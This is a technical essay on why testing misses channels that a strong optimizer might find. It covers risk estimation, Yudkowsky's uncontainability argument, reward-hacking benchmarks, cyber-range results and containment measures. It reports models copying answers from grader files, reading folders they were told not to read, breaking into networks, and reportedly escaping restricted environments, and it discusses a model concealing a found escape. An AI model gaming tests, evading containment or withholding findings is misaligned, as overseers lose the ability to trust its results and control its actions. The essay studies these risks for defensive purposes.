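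If a fuzzer has not crashed a program, any input that would crash it must belong to a behavior not yet seen. The chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore at most the chance that it reveals a new behavior. Böhme uses this bound to draw a conclusion about risk from a test that found no crashes.

The estimate has its own margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz for *N* independent trials. With 95 percent confidence, the estimate is off by no more than

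1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *N*)

For the robot's 1,000 runs, this is about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee is much weaker than the 0.5 percent estimate suggests. For 63.6 million independent inputs, it would be about 0.06 percentage points, still about 90 times Böhme's estimate. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

Developers who check the estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good need a different guarantee. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) supplies one by imagining a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit. In a simple version with a limit of 10 percent, the gambler starts with $1. Each run without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance is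 10 percent or more, the bets don't favor the gambler, who has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore good evidence that the true chance is below 10 percent. This takes 62 runs if there are no new failures, and each new failure adds about 12 more.

Li and colleagues tested their full method on records of coding agents at work, having sorted the agents' failures into 538 kinds. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent, which is a modest assurance for a fair amount of testing.

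### The same process and the same observations

All these estimates describe what would happen if the same testing continued. Böhme states that they hold only within the fuzzer's search space. If a fuzzer never generates inputs above a certain size, its results can't be used to estimate the chance of a fault that only larger inputs trigger. Most fuzzers also leave the operating system and the date unchanged, so the same is true of faults that appear only when one of these changes. Ecologists have the same problem with light traps, which don't catch insects that ignore light.

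The estimates also depend on what the testers record. Böhme's fuzzer used a tool that detects certain memory errors, so an input that leaked a password without causing such an error would have counted as harmless. If the packing robot's testers log only the number of boxes, they can't tell a run with leaning from any other. They could count a scale reading of 40 with ten boxes as a new behavior if they logged the reading too.

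The more serious problem is that an optimizer changes the sampling process. Suppose the robot's first controller leans by accident once in 100,000 runs. It will probably never lean in 1,000 test runs, and if the testers see only ordinary packing, they estimate the chance of a new behavior at zero. That is very close to the true chance of 0.001 percent. Then the robot starts learning from the scale, leans once by accident, receives 30 extra points, and before long leans on every crate. The estimate was accurate for the first controller but can't be used to predict how the robot behaves after learning.

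Fuzzers show a mild form of this effect, because many of them keep inputs that reached new code and vary them. Ten minutes into Böhme's test, the fuzzer had covered 70.5 percent of the program's statements. A related formula predicted 71.7 percent after 15 minutes, but actual coverage was 83.3 percent. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and point out that the chance of finding a particular error rises as such a search goes on. They propose estimators that correct for it, but only for the kind of search they analyze.

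The usual estimate can also be far too high when one run reveals many things at once, as Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. If a program's first run passes through 23 blocks of code, all 23 have appeared exactly once, and the estimate is 23/1, or 2,300 percent. Counting the runs that contain a block seen only once, instead of counting the blocks, keeps the estimate at or below 100 percent. On eight real programs, the corrected method's typical error was one fifth as large. So for a search that doesn't adapt, the usual estimate tends to overstate the remaining risk.

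Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where users give the system different tasks from those in the tests. They weight each result by the task's probability in use divided by its probability in testing. The tester has to know both probabilities, and the ratio can't exceed a fixed limit. If users sometimes ask for a task the tests never include, the ratio's denominator is zero and no weight can correct for the missing task.

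Tests are unlikely to find rare disasters, even when the tasks match. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of happening and a cost of $10 billion adds $10,000 to the expected cost of every run, but a few thousand tests will almost certainly miss it. Li and colleagues accept this as a limit of any method based on sampling.

### Alternatives nobody has conceived

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem for more than a century. Testers who conclude that packing is the best way to score because they have ruled out everything else in the simulator are making an eliminative inference. *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (Konstantinou, 2022) defines this as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors, and quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem's doubt about it: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

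In a 2006 book, the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford used history to argue for this doubt. Past scientists repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and later scientists accepted theories their predecessors had never considered, although the evidence available earlier also supported those theories. In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) summarize Stanford's conclusion that today's scientists have very probably not exhausted the plausible alternatives either. Bird and Layzell's argument that a simulation contains only the stimuli somebody has listed is close to an engineering version of this.

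According to Buonocore and colleagues, Juha Saatsi doubts that Stanford's argument is new, since it resembles the pessimistic induction, which holds that current theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past turned out to be false. *Author-meets-critics* (2008) accepts that the argument is new, but contends that a good answer to the pessimistic induction would also answer this argument. The suggested answer is to believe only those parts of a theory that the evidence supports best. Mizrahi, in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford's New Induction over the History of Science*, argues that the reasoning is self-defeating because philosophers have also overlooked serious objections in the past, so Stanford's supporters would have to doubt their own view.

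*Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (2022) discusses other critics, who attribute past failures to the circumstances of the time. If earlier scientists missed an alternative because they lacked some instrument or piece of mathematics, their failure is weak evidence about scientists who have it.

Engineers who know about evolved radios and timing attacks will look for stray signals and differences in running time, so what testers missed in the 1990s doesn't show that a careful team today would miss the same things. But this knowledge helps only with kinds of channel that somebody has already found. Spectre, for example, surprised engineers who already knew about timing attacks from Kocher's work.

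Testers can usually run the real system, whereas the scientists Stanford discusses can't rerun the early universe. But testers are worse off in another way, because an optimizer will move toward any case their model gets wrong if that case raises its score, and nothing similar steers a scientific theory toward its errors. Stanford's argument gives testers a reason to expect that an unlisted channel exists, but it doesn't show that the channel is dangerous.

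The selective reply seems the most useful to an engineer, who can trust the simulator's model of how boxes fit into a crate without trusting the assumption that nothing else affects the scale. The practical task is then to make safety depend on the model of how boxes fit and not on that assumption.

### What a search does establish

A flaw found by a search is worth checking even if the model is incomplete. Suppose the simulated robot lifts a box out of the crate and puts it back, and the simulator counts it twice. The testers can try the same thing on the real scale in a minute, and will find either a real exploit or a bug in the simulator. This check is unnecessary when the search runs on the actual software, as in fuzzing, because an input that crashes the program has already exposed a real fault.

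An exhaustive search that finds nothing shows that no combination of the modeled channels produces a score above 10, which is hard for people to check by hand. If the real robot then scores 40, the testers know that the cause is something the simulator leaves out or gets wrong, and they can stop looking for a clever way of stacking boxes.

Over-approximating models can support guarantees that hold even for channels nobody has thought of. Suppose the robot's program counts the boxes it places and stops at ten, regardless of the scale. In their model, the testers let the scale show any reading at any moment, and they prove that the robot never places an eleventh box. The proof covers leaning, a bent spring and a coffee cup left on the scale, even if the testers thought of none of them. It assumes that such influences reach the program only through the reading, so it doesn't cover a fault that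 changes the program's count.

The drawback is that the model supports fewer claims. If the scale can show any reading, whatever the crate holds, nobody can prove from the reading that the crate is full.

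## Whether a stronger optimizer would find the omitted channels

Every real test leaves out channels, most of which never matter. The packing robot's motors hum and warm the air, but neither effect changes the reading on the scale. An omitted channel becomes a problem only if a system finds it and gains something by using it.

### Trial and error, and inference

An optimizer can find an omitted channel by trial and error without understanding it, as happened with Layzell's evolved radios. But it must interact with the real hardware or software, and the score must change when the system happens to use the channel.

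Trial and error is slow when an exploit has several parts. Suppose an exploit takes five steps, and a system finds each one by chance once in 100 tries. If only the complete sequence raises the score, the system needs about 10 billion tries on average. If each step raises the score a little, the system can keep every step it finds, and about 500 tries are enough. Layzell's scoring rule helped the search in this way because it rewarded amplifiers, and an amplifier is a large part of a radio.

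The other route is inference from knowledge of physics, software or people. A programmer who knows how GPUs handle streams can see that a timer on one stream will miss work on another, and write the exploit at the first attempt. Inference doesn't require contact with the target, so a system could in principle prepare an exploit beforehand, but the exploit will work only if the beliefs behind it are true of the target.

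Language models can use both. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, let models play the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a mock file system that contained the answer. Three of the models played 20 runs of ten games each and remembered the earlier games in a run. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Two other models never used the file in this set-up.

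### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that people should not count on a much more intelligent system to miss what they missed. His argument starts from the idea of a domain that is rich relative to human intelligence. In such a domain, there are too many strategies, and they are too irregular, for people to find all the best ones, and people can't easily prove from the known rules that some event or goal is out of reach.

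Yudkowsky ranks some example domains from narrow to rich: the purely logical games of tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the Internet, and the real world as a whole. Physical tic-tac-toe ranks as richer than logical Go because a player with a body or a power supply can do things that the rules of the game don't mention.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes two ways this can happen. The agent may be more capable than the people trying to predict it. For example, anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue. Or the agent may be less capable overall but search options that people handle badly. The evolved radio fits the second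 description, as do most stories about surprising algorithms.

Strong uncontainability means people would not recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look useless to anyone who didn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas.

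Yudkowsky concedes that some domains are containable. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, however intelligent the player is. This holds only if the player can't affect the world except through its moves in the game. If it can use its own transistors as a radio transmitter and reach the Internet, it could pay a bystander to attack its opponent.

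Yudkowsky then argues that almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be as far as anyone knows, because most real things interact with many others. A chess player in the real world can distract the opponent, bribe the referee or switch the pieces. More precisely, he argues that people should assign at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if it has more options than a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements are provable.

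One in three is a modest figure for such a sweeping argument, and it allows a two-in-three chance that people could foresee everything the system might do. Yudkowsky also leaves open whether developers could restrict an AI's channels until the remaining ones offered nothing useful, and whether anyone could then be closer to 20 or 80 percent confident in the result. His argument is a reason not to rely heavily on containment, but it doesn't show that a particular system will get around it.

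He gives two kinds of evidence for strong uncontainability. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and have produced surprising exploits before. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, although people in both centuries had human brains. But people understand some domains well enough to set firm limits. For example, even a vastly superior chemist can't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

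The Deep Blue example gives only limited support, because a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will be a legal chess move. Being outplayed within a model is different from being surprised by something outside it, so the case for omitted channels has to rest on the claim about rich domains. The air conditioner is a better example, but it also supports the opposing view, because people in the 20th century knew about gases and electricity from experiments by earlier generations. The example shows that a difference in knowledge can prevent prediction, but not that intelligence alone can supply the knowledge.

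### What can be inferred from a few pictures

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a powerful mind would need far less data than people expect. In the story, stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, and a world full of brilliant scientists reads the changes as a picture. Each picture contains 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. After a few pictures, spaced ten years apart, the scientists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The scientists, who live in a simulation on the senders' computer, eventually take control of the senders' world. They represent an AI in this analogy, and the senders represent people.

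Yudkowsky accepts that inference has a limit but thinks it is very high. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits could in theory single out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. He claims a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

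A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputes this. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times as much. In ten seconds in a perfect vacuum, gravity would move each apple about a billionth of a meter, which no webcam could detect. (The blog post gives a tenth of that distance because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) More video doesn't help much, because frame 2,001 repeats what the first 2,000 showed. Averaging over many videos doesn't help either if the apples themselves change the airflow between them.

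To measure the gravitational attraction between objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out drafts. titotal concludes that a very intelligent system could make the discoveries of physics much faster than people did, but would still need the experiments.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claimed only that the system would be considering the right theory, while titotal argues that it could not find the theory probable. Which standard matters depends on whether the system can test its ideas on the real target. If it can, it needs only a list of hypotheses worth trying, because a wrong one does little harm. If its first attempt has to succeed, it needs to know which hypothesis is true.

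Even in Yudkowsky's story, the scientists gain control only after the senders teach them how to reply. The scientists then get Internet access, read the senders' physics papers and persuade someone to mix the contents of some vials. Pure inference gives them an early advantage, but the takeover depends on other people's experiments and on contact with the outside world.

### Agents that have seen only a simulator

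Yudkowsky also accepts that a bit carries no information about something with which it has no correlation. This matters for an agent trained only in simulation, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds afterward = odds before × (probability of the data if the channel exists / probability of the data if it does not)

For a channel that the simulator omits, the fraction is 1, so an agent that starts with even odds still has even odds after any number of runs. At the end of the post about apples, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics projects whose code included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Nobody could have worked out either theory from the pictures, because neither affected them.

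A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that the fraction is rarely exactly 1 over all the worlds an agent can imagine. A simulator is also evidence about the people who wrote it. An agent that noticed suspiciously simple collisions might conclude that it was in a simulation, and that a real scale would respond to force instead of counting boxes. No agent in the experiments described so far has done anything close to this.

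A more practical reply is that many agents bring knowledge from outside the test environment. The navigation models that Kadian and colleagues tested had trained only in simulated buildings, so they had no way to learn about glass doors that the simulator left out. A language model has trained on text about scales, radios and timing attacks before any test begins. The objection is close to decisive for an agent trained only in a simulator, provided it stops learning once it leaves, but weak for an agent with outside knowledge.

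### Noise, chaos and channels with no use

An optimizer works from an incomplete model too. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that every theory is reliable only where somebody has tested it, and that every system is subject to forces nobody has considered. An agent's plan can therefore fail because of a channel the agent left out of its model. Such a failure protects people most when they can notice the attempt and respond to it, because an agent that can try again unnoticed will learn from the failure.

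Their main argument concerns chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially until the prediction is useless. If the error grows at rate *λ*, the useful length of a forecast is

time = (1/*λ*) × ln(largest acceptable error / starting error)

If the error in a forecast doubles every day and a forecaster can accept an error 1,000 times as large as the starting one, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measurements a thousand times better extend it to about 20 days, and measurements a million times better to about 30. Returns diminish as instruments improve, and quantum uncertainty limits how good they can get. According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on past climate. They think it likely that chaos in the brain also makes some important human behavior unpredictable, which would make people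 harder to manipulate.

But many exploits don't require a long forecast. The packing robot can press on the scale and read the result at once. Digital computers suppress small physical variations, so an exploit that works on a test harness today will usually work tomorrow. Even with people, a system may not need to predict anyone in particular. If a deceptive message works on 1 percent of people and is sent to 500, the chance that it works on at least one is about 99 percent. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details are not, though they note that in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably. Their argument counts against long, precise plans that depend on how particular people or the weather will behave, but it has little bearing on short exploits with immediate feedback.

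Noise also makes many omitted channels useless. Most simulators of a robot's workspace leave out the gravitational pull between two apples, but no robot could use that pull to move a box. This weakens the inference from "everything interacts with everything" to "every domain is rich", because an interaction adds an option only if a system can control it and its effect stands out from the background. But testers can't assume that an unlisted channel is too weak to use. Layzell's circuits used signals faint enough to need amplifying, and the security researchers who expected timing to leak only a little information were wrong.

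### How often models exploit a test

Experiments with language models can measure a model's ability to exploit a test or its tendency to do so, meaning how often it exploits the test without being asked. A model that never exploits a test may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not the tendency.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured the tendency of 13 models to take shortcuts in tasks such as processing data and searching log files. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, as many public benchmarks do. One task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, noticed a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps.

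The hard versions of the tasks had the same shortcuts but took more steps to complete honestly, with a median of 23 instead of 12. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
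| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but only o3 exploited the standard ones. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Training seems to matter more. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training on text, but R1-Zero then had much more reinforcement learning. Other parts of their later training also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

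All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard tasks. Thaman attributes this to models turning to a shortcut when the honest solution becomes too complicated by comparison. If that is right, a stronger model would find shortcuts more easily but have less reason to look for them, because it would also find honest work easier. People tend to give stronger models harder work, though, which could tip the balance toward exploits.

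In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested newer models on 89 command-line tasks. They put the official solution and the tests in a folder the model could open, and used software to record any access to those files. The table shows how often each model used the files with no warning, with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and with an instruction not to read that folder.

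| Model | No warning | General warning | Folder forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |

The figures in the first column may overstate deliberate cheating because the note in the folder, as quoted in the paper, explained what the files were for but did not tell anyone to keep out. The cheating in the last column is harder to excuse, although in one run GLM-5.2 reasoned that an instruction not to read the files still allowed it to run them.

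Four of these models also attempted two other sets of programming tasks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by tailoring its program to the tests. All four did so in 78 to 100 percent of tasks, but they exploited at most 2 percent of the tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest exploit rate of the four on the command-line tasks and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. In the earlier experiments with games, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60 percent of runs but opened a file with the solution in only 10 percent. A single exploit rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a new situation.

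These experiments provide little evidence about whether models can discover channels that nobody knows about. Roth and colleagues planted their exploit, and a model could find it by listing the contents of a folder. Under the general warning, half of the first uses of it came in the first quarter of a run. Their software would not have detected an exploit that used another route, so the rates are lower limits.

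### A network with no planted way in

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides better evidence on ability. It reports a test of whether models could break into a simulated company network. The institute, a British government body, had deliberately left routes into its earlier test networks but planted none in Zero Energy, its hardest so far. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to build and secure with a security company's help, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

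| Model | Result | Median time to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours |

The two Astra models exploited weaknesses the builders had not meant to leave. If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the network would have looked secure. A failed search by one optimizer did not show what a stronger one would find in the same environment.

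The models combined the two routes to discovery. According to Constantin, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test networks. The network responded to each attempt, so the models didn't have to infer everything in advance.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favored the models: a setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, the absence of a security team watching the network, and the developer's decision to let the test run without the usual safeguards. The extra access from the setup error makes it harder to know how well the models would have done from the intended starting point. Active defenders might have noticed hours of failed attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't face any either, so their absence alone can't explain the difference between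 the models.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, and the results offer evidence for both sides. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding on 63 percent of the easy challenges compared with 14 percent, and on 39 percent of the hard ones compared with 17 percent. However, neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

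In all these tests, people asked the models to break in, so the results measure ability rather than tendency. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI is describing its own product, but its claim fits the other benchmarks, where more capable models don't always exploit more. A model with a low tendency to break in could still do so. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system trained to look for security weaknesses hacked another company on its own.

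For software, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's expectation that stronger systems will find routes that people and weaker systems missed. It doesn't support the further claim that people could not have understood those routes. It also doesn't extend to physical channels such as Layzell's radio, because none of these experiments tested whether a model would discover an unknown physical effect.

### What would favor each side

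If an agent trained only in simulation used an omitted channel the first time it acted in the real world, that would be strong evidence that an agent can find such channels by inference. Testers would have to make sure that its training data did not describe the channel. If such agents always needed real-world trials, and stronger ones needed as many as weaker ones, that would support titotal's view.

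The kind of channel a stronger optimizer finds matters as well as the number. New examples of familiar weaknesses, such as a password in the wrong file, mainly show that stronger systems search more thoroughly. A physical side channel that no specialist had described would be better evidence that real domains are rich in Yudkowsky's sense.

Researchers could also test strong uncontainability directly by showing experts a system's plans before anyone carries them out, mixed with similar plans that don't work, and asking which will succeed. If the experts could usually tell, people could still recognize a dangerous strategy in advance. If they did no better than chance on plans that later worked, the comparison with the air conditioner would be apt.

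The best evidence that a stronger optimizer would not keep finding new channels would be a small, isolated environment in which successive models found fewer new channels and eventually none, even as they improved at other tasks. The researchers would have to give the models a strong reason to search, because a model that could find a channel but did not search for one would produce the same result.

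## Ways to narrow the gap between test and reality

Testers can't list every channel a strong optimizer might find, but they can make it less likely that an unlisted one does harm. They can do this by changing the test, the real system, or the way people start relying on that system.

### Testing on several chips at once

In his original paper on the tone discriminator, Adrian Thompson proposed scoring every candidate circuit under many conditions. He expected this to produce tolerant circuits because the discriminator had worked at all the temperatures it was exposed to during the search, and its population had adapted quickly to new silicon.

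He planned to use about ten chips of the same type from separate manufacturing batches, so that they would differ as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary within the permitted range. The program would load each candidate onto every chip and score it on how well it worked under all the conditions. Since the chips would run in parallel, the search would take no longer.

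Thompson gave no formula for combining the results, and the choice of formula can change which circuit wins. Suppose circuit A scores 10 on nine chips and 0 on the tenth, while circuit B scores 8 on all ten. A has the higher average, 9 to 8, but a manufacturer would want B, which wins if circuits are ranked by their lowest score.

Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried a smaller version. He listed seven conditions that affected the tone discriminator: temperature, supply voltage, differences between chips, packaging, nearby electronics, output load, and the circuit's position on the chip. Whitley and colleagues recount that he then continued evolving the final population from the first experiment on five chips, kept at the extremes of these conditions in an apparatus he named the Evolvatron. A degree of robustness evolved in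 four of the five cases.

Seven conditions with two extremes each give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and five chips cover few of them. Testing each candidate on a single chip under all 128, at five seconds each, would take almost 11 minutes, and the 250,000 tests of the original experiment would take about five years. Thompson had warned that success was uncertain because no set-up could include every combination.

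*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a similar experiment, which again tested candidates under a range of conditions and supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the search could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behavior exactly, which no simulation had done for the first tone discriminator. Testing under varied conditions may have steered the search away from unmodeled physics. But the clock could also explain the result, because a circuit with a clock doesn't need the analog timing effects that the first circuit relied on.

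Varied tests on real hardware can expose a channel nobody has thought of, which randomizing a simulator can't do. If Layzell had tested each circuit in two buildings, those that relied on the PCs in his laboratory would probably have scored lower in the other. The tests would still miss a channel common to all the sites. For example, a circuit that took its timing from mains hum could pass in ten British laboratories, where the mains runs at 50 Hz, and fail in the United States, where it runs at 60 Hz.

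Varying the training conditions also doesn't discourage an exploit that works in all of them. The packing robot gains 30 points by leaning on any similar scale, so training it on ten such scales would make it better at leaning.

A circuit selected on ten chips also needs a test on new ones, because the search favors circuits that suit the original ten. Even if it works on ten new chips picked at random, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it would fail on fewer than about 26 percent of all such chips.

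Another approach is to repeat the search whenever conditions change, so that no single design has to tolerate every condition. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, re-evolved circuits on a hot chip and recovered their function at temperatures up to 280 °C. However, the equipment must be able to score circuits wherever it is used, and each new search can exploit whatever channels exist there.

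Understanding how a design works can also support conclusions that a short test can't. The search tested each tone discriminator for only five seconds, too short to rule out a fault that develops over days. Thompson later found that the circuit returns to the same stable state during the high half of every input cycle. Since nothing carries over for long, such a fault is very unlikely, even though part of the timing mechanism is still unexplained.

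### Removing channels

A result from a model holds in reality if the model includes everything that can happen there. Engineers can extend the model, as researchers did with leakage contracts for processors, or they can remove from the real system whatever the model leaves out.

| Barrier | Procedure | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Put the device in a metal enclosure and filter its power supply | No unfiltered cable enters the enclosure, and the metal blocks the relevant frequencies |
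| Isolation | Run the system in a sandbox, an environment that allows only a short list of exchanges with the outside | The software that enforces the list has no flaws, and the permitted exchanges carry nothing else |
| Fixed timing | Hold every answer until a set time | No answer takes longer than that, and nothing else an observer can measure depends on the secret |
| Offline copies | Supply saved copies of websites and databases instead of live ones | The copies don't contain the answers to the test, and nobody connects the system to live data later |

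The conditions in the last column amount to a model of the barrier, and that model can omit a channel too. Testers also can't remove a channel that they need for scoring. A metal enclosure would have kept most of the PCs' radio signals away from Layzell's board, but cables still had to connect the board to the computer that configured it and the instruments that measured it. Some circuits used one of those instruments, the oscilloscope, as a path to ground.

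A small exception can weaken a barrier such as fixed response timing. Suppose a server usually needs 40 to 90 milliseconds to calculate an answer, depending on a secret key. If it sends every answer after exactly 100 milliseconds, the delay reveals nothing about the key. But if a few calculations take longer and the server sends those answers after 200 milliseconds, an observer can tell the two groups apart and learn up to one bit per answer. Thousands of answers may be enough to reveal a 256-bit key.

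Engineers often combine barriers so that one failure isn't enough to break containment. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that programs written by its models would have to run in stronger sandboxes. The company also rearranged its network boundaries so that a compromised job could not by itself open a route to the internet or to internal networks.

The benefit of a second barrier depends on whether the two can fail for the same reason. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 0.5 percent chance of a flaw that defeats both, such as a mistake in software they share, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.51 percent, roughly 50 times higher. Engineers can calculate the 1 in 10,000 figure from what they know about each barrier, but they may not know about the shared flaw.

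Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that in September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted environment. The company had strengthened its barriers a month earlier. It said it would not resume until it had confirmed the fix and let specialists attack the system again.

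A barrier also has to remain in place after testing. If a fence keeps the packing robot's arm off the scale in the laboratory but the warehouse has no fence, the tests don't cover the system the warehouse will use. Similarly, a model trained on offline copies may behave well because it had access to nothing else, so its results are weak evidence of what it will do once a customer connects it to the live internet.

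### Letting a capable adversary search first

Engineers can overlook a way through their own barriers, so they can ask someone else to attack the real setup before they rely on it. The attacker needs enough time, a reason to try hard, and the same access as the system the barriers must contain. The engineers then fix whatever flaws the attacker finds and have it try again, as Wang and colleagues did with BenchJack on software benchmarks.

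*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that since the September pause, OpenAI has run its frontier training without live internet access and has had its strongest models continually test the containment. Continual testing makes sense because engineers keep changing the software and the network, and any change can open a new way out. Models can also test far more often than human specialists, and the strongest ones are closest in ability to the systems OpenAI has to contain.

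The results apply mainly to adversaries of similar strength, as the AI Security Institute's tests on its Zero Energy network showed. If OpenAI's strongest current model finds no way out of its containment, that is good evidence that the containment holds against that model and weaker ones, but much weaker evidence that it will hold against the next model.

Testers can measure how thorough an adversary is by planting flaws. Suppose they plant 20, and the adversary finds 18 of them along with 9 that nobody planted. If it finds both kinds equally easily, it has found about 90 percent of each, so there were about 10 unplanted flaws and about one remains. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. Unplanted flaws of an unfamiliar kind may be harder to find, so more than one may remain.

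The method also depends on the adversary reporting what it finds. If a model found a way out and said nothing, its report would look the same as if it had found none. Testers can reduce this risk by recording everything the model does. They can also use human specialists and models from other developers, because these are less likely to share the model's blind spots or its reasons for withholding a finding.

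### Deploying in stages

Developers can limit the damage from channels that every test has missed by giving a system to a few users first, watching what it does, and expanding access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. The company gave some of its staff access to a model built for long-running tasks, and they saw new kinds of failure that its usual tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access, used the failures to design new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately.

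The case is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, but OpenAI is describing its own work, and the case can't show how many other failures went unnoticed.

A first stage with no serious incidents justifies only a modest expansion. If 1,000 runs produce no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a second stage of 10,000 runs would produce about 30 incidents, and one of 100,000 runs would produce about 300. Developers who expand in smaller steps have fewer incidents before they notice the problem, but take longer to reach all their users.

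Monitoring helps only if somebody can stop the system in time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a suspicious process unless its staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Because these limits apply to different steps, a detected problem could continue for about half an hour in the worst case. An agent taking one action per second could take 1,800 actions in that time, and a thousand such agents could take 1.8 million.

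A halt also can't undo what an agent has already done, and some actions, such as sending a secret to a stranger, can't be reversed afterward. Requiring approval in advance is safer for those actions, but it makes the system slower and less useful. Monitoring also takes computing power, and eWeek describes the overhead of OpenAI's safeguards as substantial.

### Unknown hazards on the road

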